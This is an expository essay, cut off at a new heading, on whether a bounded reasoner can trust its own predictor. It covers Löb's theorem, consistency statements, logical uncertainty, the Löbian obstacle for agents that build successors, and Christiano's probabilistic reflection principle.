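# Whether a Bounded Reasoner Can Trust Its Own Predictor: Soundness, Logical Uncertainty and Consistency Statements

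## Predictors of mathematical facts and what it means to call one sound

A predictor of mathematical facts is a procedure that assigns each mathematical sentence it is given a verdict or a probability. Predictors are useful because many questions with definite answers take too much computation to settle, and people who need the answers have to act without them. Philosophers and logicians have asked since the 1950s what would make a probability for a mathematical claim reasonable. A narrower question is how far anyone can rely on such a probability, and this becomes harder to answer when the predictor accepts sentences about its own outputs. The predictor is a program, so its reliability is also a mathematical question, and theorems by Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) restrict what a reasoner can prove about its own reliability.

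Suppose a user has a program that takes ten years to run and then prints 0 or 1. A predictor runs for a minute and assigns probability 0.95 to the program printing 1. The user wants to know whether to rely on that number, and running the program would settle this only after ten years. The user can check the predictor's record on shorter programs, whose outputs are known, and hope that the record carries over. Someone might also be able to prove a theorem about the predictor. Or the user can ask the predictor itself, since "at least 95% of the claims about such programs that this predictor rates at 0.95 or more are true" can be stated precisely as a mathematical sentence. It is far from clear how much the user should trust the predictor's answer.

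### Uncertainty that thinking alone can remove

The user in this example has the program's full text and its input, so no measurement of the outside world is missing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a computer's output. Uncertainty is empirical when someone does not know the input, for example because a coin toss they did not see determined it. Only observation removes this kind. Uncertainty is logical when they know the algorithm and the input but have not had time to work out the result, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even. Logical uncertainty concerns something that one's axioms, or a computation, already settle, so thinking for longer removes it without any new observation.

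People regularly handle this kind of uncertainty, often sensibly. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, if asked for the 10^100th digit of π, would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth. They would do so even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often. Someone who has not yet tried dividing a very large number N can reasonably use the prime number theorem to estimate the probability that N is prime as 1/ln N.

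Ordinary probability theory does not allow these guesses. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that it is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it (in the logician's sense, in which every statement implies a theorem). A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good saw the difficulty in 1950. The theory assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows every consequence of every hypothesis. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the assumption with a Rube Goldberg machine inside a box, which drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure which machine the box holds, but requires a reasoner who knows exactly which machine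 it is to be sure where the ball comes out.

The Dutch book argument, the usual defence of the probability laws, does not show where to relax them. It says that anyone who breaks the laws will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. But a bookie who has already computed the digit of π can take money from anyone who has not, however sensible their odds, so immunity to every such bet requires omniscience. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adopts it.

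The problem has an exact form. A theory is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it; the standard one for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment P of probabilities to sentences coherent with respect to a theory T if

- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ, and
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

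These demands are stronger than they look. PA proves the correct output of every computation that terminates, since a record of the computation's steps can be turned into a proof. A coherent P therefore gives probability 1 to the right answer about the ten-year program, and a user who had P would not need to wait. But no computable assignment is coherent for a theory as rich as PA, so nobody can have such a P, which describes what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever.

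It is too weak to require only that the predictor's probabilities approach a coherent assignment as it runs longer. A procedure could meet this requirement by assigning arbitrary numbers to "the program prints 1" for ten years while it runs the program, then switching to the correct answer. Other proposals, by Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014, apply the law Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This leaves open which probabilities the reasoner should use before then, which is when the user needs them. The best developed answer so far is logical induction, which requires roughly that no efficient betting strategy can profit without limit from the predictor's probabilities.

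### Theories, proofs and Con(T)

The simplest predictor is a program that searches through the proofs of some theory and outputs "true" for φ when it finds a proof of φ. It doesn't assign probabilities, and it may search forever without reaching a verdict. Logicians have understood its limits for most of a century, and the limits of more sophisticated predictors closely resemble them, so the simple case is worth examining in some detail.

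A formal theory has axioms that a machine can recognise and rules of inference that a machine can apply. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a machine can check it. PA has axioms for zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property that a formula of arithmetic can express: if 0 has the property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

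Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers. Checking a proof is a computation, and PA can express facts about computations, so there is a formula of arithmetic that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the sentence coded by the second. The sentence "some number codes a proof of φ" is therefore a sentence about numbers, which logicians abbreviate as □φ when the theory is clear from context. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity, such as "0 is not equal to 0". A theory T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥, written Con(T), expresses this.

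Someone who relies on T as a predictor might be relying on any of these claims:

- T is consistent.
- T is sound about halting: every program that T proves to halt does halt. (Logicians speak of Σ₁-soundness or 1-consistency.)
- T is sound: everything T proves is true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Soundness entails soundness about halting, which entails consistency, but neither converse holds. The second entailment holds because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that an endless loop halts.

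A consistent theory T that extends PA is never wrong about what a terminating program prints. If T proved that the ten-year program prints 1 when it in fact prints 0, the record of the run would give a proof in T that it prints 0, and T would be inconsistent. T is also never wrong when it proves that a program runs forever, because if the program halted, the record of its run would give a proof in T that it halts. But a consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it in fact runs forever.

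### A consistent theory with a false theorem

It does go wrong in the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which has all the axioms of PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician believes the extra axiom is false, but the theory is consistent if PA is. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T) if it has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms and contains enough arithmetic, as PA does. If PA + ¬Con(PA) led to a contradiction, PA alone would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which by Gödel's theorem would make PA inconsistent.

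Consider a program that lists the proofs of PA and halts when it reaches a proof of ⊥. The extra axiom, ¬Con(PA), amounts to the statement that this program halts. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever. A user who took PA + ¬Con(PA) as a predictor would then wait forever for a result, and the theory would never contradict itself. For each particular number n, it correctly proves that the program has not halted by step n, but it also proves that the program halts at some step. Any single proof uses only finitely many of the facts about particular steps, so no proof can use them all to refute the axiom. Gödel called this defect ω-inconsistency. A theory has it when it proves that some number has a property and also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not have it.

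PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency. This is because its extra axiom is that PA is inconsistent, and every proof in PA is also a proof in PA + ¬Con(PA).

A false axiom can be consistent with the others because they can all hold together in a structure other than the intended one. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms hold, and every consistent theory has at least one. The intended model of PA consists of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "true" in arithmetic means true in that model. But the axioms of PA also hold in nonstandard models, which begin with a copy of the ordinary numbers and contain further elements larger than all of them. In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), some element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of ⊥". This must be one of the extra elements, because PA refutes the formula for each ordinary number. It does not code an actual proof, because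 an actual proof has a finite number of lines and this one has a nonstandard number of them.

By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, the probability assignments coherent with respect to PA correspond exactly to probability distributions over the models of PA, where P(φ) is the probability that φ holds in a randomly drawn model. Every theorem of PA, including each one that states a digit of π, holds in all of these models, so a coherent reasoner is certain of even the 10^100th digit. The reasoner can still be unsure whether PA is consistent, because sentences such as Con(PA) hold in some models and fail in others.

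Soundness about halting is weaker than full soundness. Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is ω-inconsistent gives a theory that is itself ω-consistent, by an argument that parallels Gödel's. An ω-consistent theory never proves that a program halts when it does not. The enlarged theory is therefore right about every halting question it settles, even though its added axiom is false. That axiom has a more complicated logical form than a statement about halting.

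### Löb's theorem

For a theory T, the conditional □φ → φ, called a reflection principle, means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. One would expect a reasoner who uses T to accept this for every φ. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability. Löb showed three years later that it does and, more generally, that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

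The proof needs three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, states them as follows.

- P1: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. (A proof is a finite object, and T can verify that it is one.)
- P2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (Join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and add ψ as the last line.)
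- P3: T proves □φ → □□φ. (This is P1 again, with its justification carried out inside T. For PA that takes about a dozen pages.)

The proof also requires the diagonal lemma, the standard tool for building self-referential sentences in arithmetic. The lemma states that for any property of sentences that T can express, there is a sentence S for which T proves that S holds if and only if S has the property. The proof applies the lemma to the property "if T proves this sentence, then φ" and assumes that T proves □φ → φ. The derivation has twelve lines, each provable in T.

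1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), from line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 4 by P2.
6. □S → □□S, by P3.
7. □S → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □S → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □S, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb replaces truth with provability, which removes the paradox. We take the step from "φ is true" to φ for granted, but the corresponding step from □φ to φ at line 8 is an assumption that a theory may or may not satisfy. The theorem shows that T proves an instance □φ → φ of the reflection principle only if it proves φ. The converse is trivial, because a conditional with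 a provable consequent is provable.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥. The conditional □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

The theorem concerns proofs in T itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses, it does not stop mathematicians from establishing a theory's consistency by some other argument that they find conclusive. A proof of Con(T) in T would not have reassured anyone anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency. The theorem still matters, because no theory weaker than T can prove Con(T) either. Anyone who wants a proof that T is consistent must therefore use a theory that goes beyond T in some respect, and someone who doubted T has little reason to accept that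 theory.

Other predicates besides provability satisfy P1, P2 and P3, the only properties of □ that the derivation used, so Löb's theorem applies to them too. If "the predictor outputs 'true' for φ" satisfies these properties for the theory in which a user reasons, then the user cannot prove that the predictor is right about φ without proving φ, so the predictor saves no work.

### Sound verdicts and sound probabilities

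A predictor that gives verdicts is sound, in the same sense as a theory, if φ is true whenever the predictor outputs "true" for φ. A single counterexample shows that it is unsound. A predictor that never outputs anything is also sound, so soundness does not measure how useful a predictor is.

Soundness has to be defined differently for a predictor that gives probabilities. If the ten-year program finally prints 0, we can't tell from that one case whether the user was unlucky or badly advised. A workable definition is that a predictor is sound if the claims to which it gives probability p or more hold with probability at least p. But the program either prints 1 or doesn't, so we still have to explain what the second "probability" in that definition means.

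Soundness can mean that, among the claims to which a predictor gives probability p, a proportion of roughly p or more are true. This is close to calibration, which Garrabrant and colleagues list among the marks of good reasoning about logic, and which requires the proportion to be about p. Calibration rules out both overconfidence and underconfidence, whereas soundness rules out only overconfidence. Suppose the predictor gives exactly 0.9 to a thousand claims. If 850 of them are true, it is neither calibrated nor sound at that level. If 990 are true, it is sound but badly calibrated, and a user who relies on it will at worst be too careful.

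Calibration is measured over a collection of claims, so a predictor can be well calibrated overall and still be unreliable on the claims that matter to the user. Of the thousand claims, 900 may be true, as predicted, while all 100 failures concern long programs of the kind the user runs. A predictor can also be well calibrated while providing very little information. If the digits of π behave as they seem to, assigning probability one tenth to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for every n is almost perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't identify any of the digits.

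Trust can instead refer to the user's own degree of belief. In this sense, a user trusts the predictor if, on learning that it assigns φ a probability of at least p, the user does too. Because this trust is an attitude of the user, she may lack it even when the predictor's record would justify it, or have it without any justification. The predictor can also be the user's own later self. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner working on a hard problem should expect her future beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones, and they call this self-trust.

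Giving a sentence probability 1 amounts to a verdict that it is true. Reasoners under logical uncertainty are commonly required to give a mathematical sentence probability 1 only if they have a proof of it. A predictor that follows this rule gives probability 1 only to theorems, and whether those theorems are true depends on whether the theory behind the predictor is sound.

### Single outputs and general statements

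A user can trust each output of a predictor individually without being able to assert that all its outputs are right. For example, if PA is consistent, then for each number n it proves that n does not code a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove Con(PA), the single sentence "no number codes a proof of ⊥".

In the weakest form of trust, the user accepts φ whenever the predictor outputs "true" for φ. If the predictor searches through the proofs of PA and the user reasons in PA, this requires no new assumptions, because any proof the predictor finds is also a proof for the user. Accepting the conditional "if the predictor outputs 'true' for φ, then φ" before seeing the output requires more trust. For this predictor, the conditional is □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem the user can prove it only for those φ that PA already proves.

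A general statement about all outputs is stronger still, and arithmetic cannot express it in full. Expressing "Every sentence that PA proves is true" would require a truth formula W such that the theory proves W(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Any such W would satisfy P1 to P3. The theory would also prove W(φ) → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ and be inconsistent. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define its own truth predicate. Truth can still be defined for limited kinds of sentence. For example, arithmetic can express "Every program that PA proves to halt does halt", which is what the user of a halting predictor would like to know. PA does not prove this sentence, because it implies Con(PA).

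A user who sees each output and can inspect its proof can accept outputs one at a time, but a user who must delegate a whole class of decisions in advance needs a general statement that the predictor is sound, or an adequate substitute. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is about to build a more capable successor. The agent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will conclude, because then the successor would not be more capable. It would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons in much the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. In a formal theory that includes enough arithmetic, permitting this kind of argument leads to inconsistency. Soares and Fallenstein add that many of these obstacles carry over directly to early probabilistic logics, although a probabilistic form of reflection that tolerates an arbitrarily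 small error avoids some of them.

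## Why a predictor cannot fully assert its own soundness

A predictor searches through the proofs of a theory T that includes PA and outputs the theorems it finds. Its builders may want it to assert its own soundness, so they could add to T, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if I output φ, then φ", where "I" means the predictor with the new axioms included. A list of axioms can refer to itself because a program can contain a description of its own text, by the same technique as the diagonal lemma. Adding these axioms to T gives the theory T*.

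T* is inconsistent. For every φ, □φ → φ is an axiom of T*, where □ now means provability in T*. By Löb's theorem, T* therefore proves every φ, including 0 = 1, and the predictor outputs every sentence. Adding even the single axiom "if I output ⊥, then ⊥" would make the theory inconsistent, since this axiom is the enlarged theory's own consistency statement.

The problem arises when the new axioms refer to the theory that contains them. Suppose they instead refer only to the old predictor, T, and read "if T proves φ, then φ". The resulting theory, T₁, is sound whenever T is, and anyone who believes the theorems of T should accept it. But T₁ has theorems that T lacks, such as Con(T), and the new axioms do not cover those. A user who wants T₁ to assert its own soundness therefore faces the original problem again.

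### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for an agent that builds another agent. Their agents are cautious: each takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to its goal. Suppose agent A looks after a reservoir, and its goal G is that the town below stays dry. A is too slow to work through every pattern of rainfall, so it considers building a faster agent, B, to operate the gates. B has the same axioms and follows the same rule. Before A may build B, it has to prove that B's actions will lead to G. The argument ought to be short:

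1. If B performs an action b, then T proves that b leads to G. (A can verify this by reading B's program.)
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G.
3. So any action that B performs leads to G.

Line 2 is an instance of □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, A can prove it only for actions that A can already prove safe. A would therefore have to examine every action B might take, which is the work it wanted to hand over. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It matters because of the Vingean principle, which requires an account of trust to allow for successors whose actions the builder cannot predict. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this principle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as well.

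A can avoid the obstacle when it does not need the general statement. If A can simulate B, it can check what B will do. If B hands over each proof before acting on it, A can check the proof and accept the conclusion. The difficulty arises only with proofs A has not yet seen, including its own future proofs, since A's future self is another agent with the same axioms.

A stronger theory helps for only one generation. If A reasons in T₁, line 2 is an axiom, and A can approve a B that reasons in T. But B cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T, so the next agent must use a weaker theory. For n generations, the first agent needs a theory Tₙ from a sequence in which each theory adds the soundness of the previous one, and each successor's theory is one step weaker than its builder's. If A instead starts with the axioms of all these theories together, it can prove that each theory is sound.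 By Löb's theorem, however, it cannot prove that the whole collection is sound, so it still cannot approve a successor with all of its own axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found agents that avoid this weakening by changing the logic or the rule for acting, though these designs had their own oddities.

### Trust without a theorem

People rely on their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, so one may ask why an agent needs one. A more careful version of this objection is that soundness relates a logic's symbols to the things they stand for, while the logic manipulates only the symbols. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from the rules it has and still be wrong about real games, and no derivation from its rules will reveal the mistake. On this view, the belief that a logic fits the world belongs outside the logic, and an agent shows that it has this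 belief whenever it acts on a conclusion it has derived. The belief also covers proofs from any source, so A should treat B's proofs as it treats its own, and the obstacle disappears. The objector adds that if Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's notion of trust implies that an agent doesn't even trust itself, the notion is at fault.

The objection is right that Löb's theorem does not make it unreasonable to rely on a logic. A can act on its own proofs without using line 2. But A has to decide whether to build B before any of B's proofs exist. If the outside belief does not affect that decision, A still lacks a proof that building B leads to G, so its rule forbids building B. If the belief does affect the decision, A is in effect using T₁, which is T together with the claim that T is sound. A can then approve a B that acts on proofs in T, but not a B that uses T₁ as A now does, so the outside belief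 does not remove the ladder.

A defender can reply that B needs only to produce valid proofs in T, and that whether B will act on them properly is a separate problem. That arrangement would work, and may be all that some builders want, but A would no longer be delegating to an equal, because B would decide from a weaker basis than A does. The dispute depends on the difference between trusting a logic tacitly, by using it, and endorsing it explicitly. An agent can use a logic without endorsing it, just as someone can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out tacit trust, but it prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from explicitly endorsing all of the logic it uses, and approving an equal requires that endorsement.

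An agent could believe in its own soundness without being certain of it, and revise that belief if its conclusions turn out badly. This part of the objection is easier to accept.

### A sentence about its own probability

Using probabilities does not by itself remove the difficulty. Let P be the predictor's assignment of probabilities, and let its language contain a symbol for P, so that it can assign probabilities to sentences about its own outputs. Inside quotation marks, "P" means this symbol. By the diagonal lemma, for any rational p with 0 < p ≤ 1 there is a sentence L provably equivalent to "P(L) < p". L is a probabilistic version of the liar sentence.

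Suppose the predictor assigns probability 1 to every true comparison between P(φ), its own probability for φ, and a number, and probability 0 to every false one.

- If P(L) < p, then P gives probability 1 to "P(L) < p". This sentence is equivalent to L, so P(L) = 1, which is not below p.
- If P(L) ≥ p, then P gives probability 0 to "P(L) < p", so P(L) = 0, which is below p.

Both cases are contradictory, so no predictor that gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities can know its own values exactly.

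A small amount of doubt doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose p = 0.5 and the predictor gives at least 0.99 to every true comparison and at most 0.01 to every false one. If P(L) is below 0.5, L is true, so P(L) must be at least 0.99. If P(L) is 0.5 or more, L is false, so P(L) must be at most 0.01. Both cases are impossible, so the predictor has to be seriously unsure about some comparison.

The usual way to avoid L is to assign probabilities only to sentences that do not mention probability. This also excludes the question that the user of a predictor wants to ask, which is whether most of the claims it rates at 0.95 or more are true. One can introduce a second probability function for sentences about the first, and a third for sentences about the second, but this brings back the ladder. *How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which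 some sentences never receive a truth value. Principles about one's own probabilities are then stated in terms of the truth of statements about those probabilities, so they do not apply to statements that lack a truth value. The drawback is that the theory may determine only that a sentence's probability is between 0 and 1, which gives the user no usable number.

### The reflection principle of Christiano and co-authors

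Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found in 2013 that the predictor can keep a number for every sentence if it gives up exactness about its own values. They did the work at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the theory of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a theory that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

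if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.42, for example, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that the value lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.4199 and 0.4201. It need not assign probability 1 to the statement that the value is exactly 0.42.

P cannot satisfy this principle trivially by being certain of every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b", because many of these statements contradict one another and P must be coherent. Coherence also yields a converse, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post announcing the result, states alongside the principle. If P gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies in that range. If P(φ) were below a, for example, P would be certain of that and would give the statement probability zero.

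L now has a consistent value, p. If P(L) were below or above p, P would be certain of that, and the earlier contradiction would follow. If P(L) is exactly p, the principle makes P certain only that P(L) is very close to p, so P can still be uncertain whether P(L) is below p. Since L is equivalent to "P(L) < p", coherence requires P to give both sentences probability p, which the principle allows. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". P assigns it a probability of 30%. P also assigns a 30% probability to that value being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% probability to it being 0.3 or more, but is certain that it is over 0.2999.

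The doubt concerns differences smaller than any ordinary fraction. P corresponds to a probability distribution over models. In models with total probability 30%, the symbol "P" assigns L a value below 0.3 but above 0.3 − 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. No ordinary real number meets both conditions, so these models are nonstandard.

Showing that one assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once is harder, because changing one value can change which statements about P are true. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria. For each coherent assignment P that gives T's axioms probability 1, consider every coherent assignment P′ that gives probability 1 to those axioms and to every true statement "a < P(φ) < b" about P. At least one P′ exists, because one can interpret the symbol "P" as the actual values of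 P. The statements are true of P but may be false of P′, whose values can differ from P's. The proof therefore has to show that some P is one of its own P′s.

Kakutani's theorem provides the fixed point under conditions that hold here. The coherent assignments form a compact, convex set, and a mixture of two assignments suitable for a given P is also suitable for P. The theorem also requires that if a sequence of assignments approaches P, and assignments suitable for them approach P′, then P′ is suitable for P. The principle uses strict inequalities to meet this requirement. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is the value that any close enough assignment gives to φ. If the principle used "a ≤ P(φ)" instead, P(φ) could equal a while the assignments approaching P all gave φ values slightly below a.

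For L alone, a graph can show this step, with P(L) on the horizontal axis and the probability that P assigns to "P(L) < p" on the vertical axis. Coherence requires the two to be equal, so the solution must lie on the diagonal. Under exact self-knowledge, the graph drops from 1 to 0 at P(L) = p and misses the diagonal. The reflection principle allows every height at P(L) = p, so a vertical line fills the gap, and the diagonal crosses it at height p.

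The proof does not construct P, and no program could compute it, because coherence alone rules that out. If a program could compute P, someone could write a program d that estimates P("d prints 1") to within a quarter, prints 0 if the estimate is above a half, and prints 1 otherwise. Since d halts, a coherent P gives "d prints 1" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If d prints 1, the estimate is therefore at least 0.75, so d prints 0. If d prints 0, the estimate is at most 0.25, so d prints 1. Both cases are contradictory.

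No one could therefore run P as a predictor, though a distribution with a property slightly weaker than computability may be possible. Christiano asked whether an arithmetical formula could define a distribution that reflects on that same formula. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses his question, again using Kakutani's theorem. "Limit-computable" means that, for each probability, a program can print a sequence of estimates that converges to it, without ever indicating how close the estimates are.

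### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Löb's theorem might return in a probabilistic form, and Stuart Armstrong examined this possibility in 2013. He replaced □φ by "P(φ) ≥ 1 − a". The probabilistic theorem would then state that, for a below 1, a system that proves "if P(φ) ≥ 1 − a, then φ" also proves φ. (Here the system proves a sentence if it gives it probability 1.) The three derivability conditions behind Löb's proof carry over with small losses:

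- If the system proves φ, it proves that P(φ) is above any given number less than 1.
- The system proves that if P(φ → ψ) ≥ 1 − a and P(φ) ≥ 1 − b, then P(ψ) ≥ 1 − a − b.
- The system proves that if P(φ) ≥ 1 − a, then P gives a probability as near 1 as one likes to "P(φ) ≥ 1 − a − b", where b can be as small as one likes but not zero.

The margin b in the last condition stops the proof. Suppose the system proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", and let S be equivalent to "if P(S) ≥ 0.95, then φ". Löb's steps lead to "if P(S) ≥ c, then φ" for any c above 0.95, such as 0.951. Proving S requires the same result for c = 0.95, which these steps don't establish.

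Armstrong also gave a counterexample, since a theorem can be true even if its usual proof fails. Let φ be ⊥. The system proves ¬⊥, so it proves P(¬⊥) ≥ 0.99. If it also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves P(⊥) ≤ 0.01. This refutes "P(⊥) ≥ 0.9", so the system proves "if P(⊥) ≥ 0.9, then ⊥", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. Yet it does not prove ⊥. The same argument works for every a below 1.

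The margin b therefore cannot be zero. If it were, Löb's derivation would work, and a system that could prove its probabilities add up to 1 would also prove ⊥. Any logic of belief that accepts "if I believe φ, then φ" has to weaken one of the three conditions, and here an arbitrarily small weakening is enough.

Armstrong's counterexample does not rule out one probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, in which φ follows if the system proves "if P(φ) > 0, then φ". Refuting this version in the same way would require the system to prove that P(⊥) is exactly 0, but Armstrong's conditions give only that it is below each positive number. He did not think this version would do much harm. A system that knows its probabilities only to within a margin can rarely exclude P(φ) > 0, so proving φ from that assumption is close to proving it outright. Demski and colleagues therefore put the result slightly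 too broadly when they report Armstrong as observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Without Löb's theorem, some questions that it settled are open again. Löb answered Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability. The probabilistic counterpart of such a sentence is K, which is equivalent to "P(K) > 0.5", or "this sentence is probably true". *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse such sentences by proving a probabilistic Löb theorem. The reflection principle allows P(K) to be 0, 0.5 or 1, because a value above 0.5 forces P(K) to be 1 and a value below 0.5 forces it to be 0. The principle therefore doesn't determine whether a predictor is certain that K is true or certain that it is false.

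### Which claims of soundness the repaired predictor accepts

The principle determines what probability P assigns to several claims about its own reliability. Here φ is any sentence, T is the theory P starts from, and L is the liar sentence for a threshold p below 1.

| Claim | Probability that P gives it |
|---|---|
| "P(⊥) < ε", for any rational ε above 0 | 1 |
| "If P(φ) > p, then φ" | at least p |
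| "If P(L) < p, then P is certain that P(L) < p" | 1 − p |
| L, which is false | p |
| Con(T) | any value, depending on the choice of P |

The second claim is the closest P can come to expressing soundness at level p for a single sentence φ. If P(φ) is above p, then P assigns probability 1 to that fact, so the conditional is exactly as probable as φ. If P(φ) is below p, then P assigns probability 1 to the antecedent being false, so the conditional also has probability 1. In the borderline case the conditional is at least as probable as φ, because φ implies it. The conditional therefore always has probability at least p, which is the degree of self-trust one would hope for. P still cannot express the claim that *all* sentences rated above p are true, because that would need the truth predicate that Tarski's theorem rules out.

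P assigns a much lower probability to the reflection principle. The claim about L in the table is an instance of that principle, and P satisfies it. But P assigns "P(L) < p" probability exactly p, and so assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability is below 1. Under P, the claim therefore fails whenever its antecedent is true, which has probability p. If p is 0.99, P assigns 99% probability to a violation of the principle, even though P never violates it. P can assign probability 1 to a version with margins: if P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability close to 1 to P(φ) being below b plus a small amount.

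The fourth claim is a failure of soundness. L is the claim that P(L) is below p, but P(L) equals p, so L is false. We can write a thousand variants of L with the threshold 0.99, and P will give each of them probability 0.99 although all are false. With a threshold of 1, P gives probability 1 to L, which is the claim that P(L) is below 1. For each ordinary positive integer n, P also gives probability 1 to the claim that P(L) exceeds 1 − 1/n. These claims cannot all be true, although any finite number of them are consistent, a pattern Gödel called ω-inconsistency. A user who avoids sentences that depend on exact thresholds may never meet the problem, but still cannot say in general that P is sound, even about the claims to which it gives probability 1.

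The reflection principle also does not determine which theory P assigns probability 1. The construction can start from any consistent theory, including PA + ¬Con(PA). In that case, the resulting assignment satisfies the principle completely, so its beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate, but it assigns probability 1 to the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

### Successors that reason with probabilities

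*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would require a computable version of P and a worked example of an agent that uses it to modify itself. Demski and colleagues drop the requirement that an agent prove its actions are good. Their agents maximise expected utility, and one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Because this kind of trust is a preference, Löb's theorem does not directly apply to it.

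Demski and colleagues sketch two results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's behavior, not on how it thinks. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation has fixed everything and no part of the agent has to trust another, so the result does not meet the Vingean principle.

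In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately, while unsure how it will respond elsewhere. This is closer to A's position when it considers building B. To show that such an agent won't prefer to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action. They concede that trust then depends on the agent believing its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then look for weaker assumptions, under which the agent would have to reason about its own later choices.

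## How a logical inductor comes to trust the axioms it reasons from

No program can compute the assignment P that satisfies the reflection principle, and P can give Con(T) any probability. A logical inductor is a computable predictor that issues new probabilities each day, and most of what can be proved about it concerns how they change over time. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their 2017 account that they designed logical inductors to meet only two requirements: a program can compute the probabilities, and no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them. All the other properties of logical inductors, including a form of trust in the axioms, follow from these two.

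### A market in sentences

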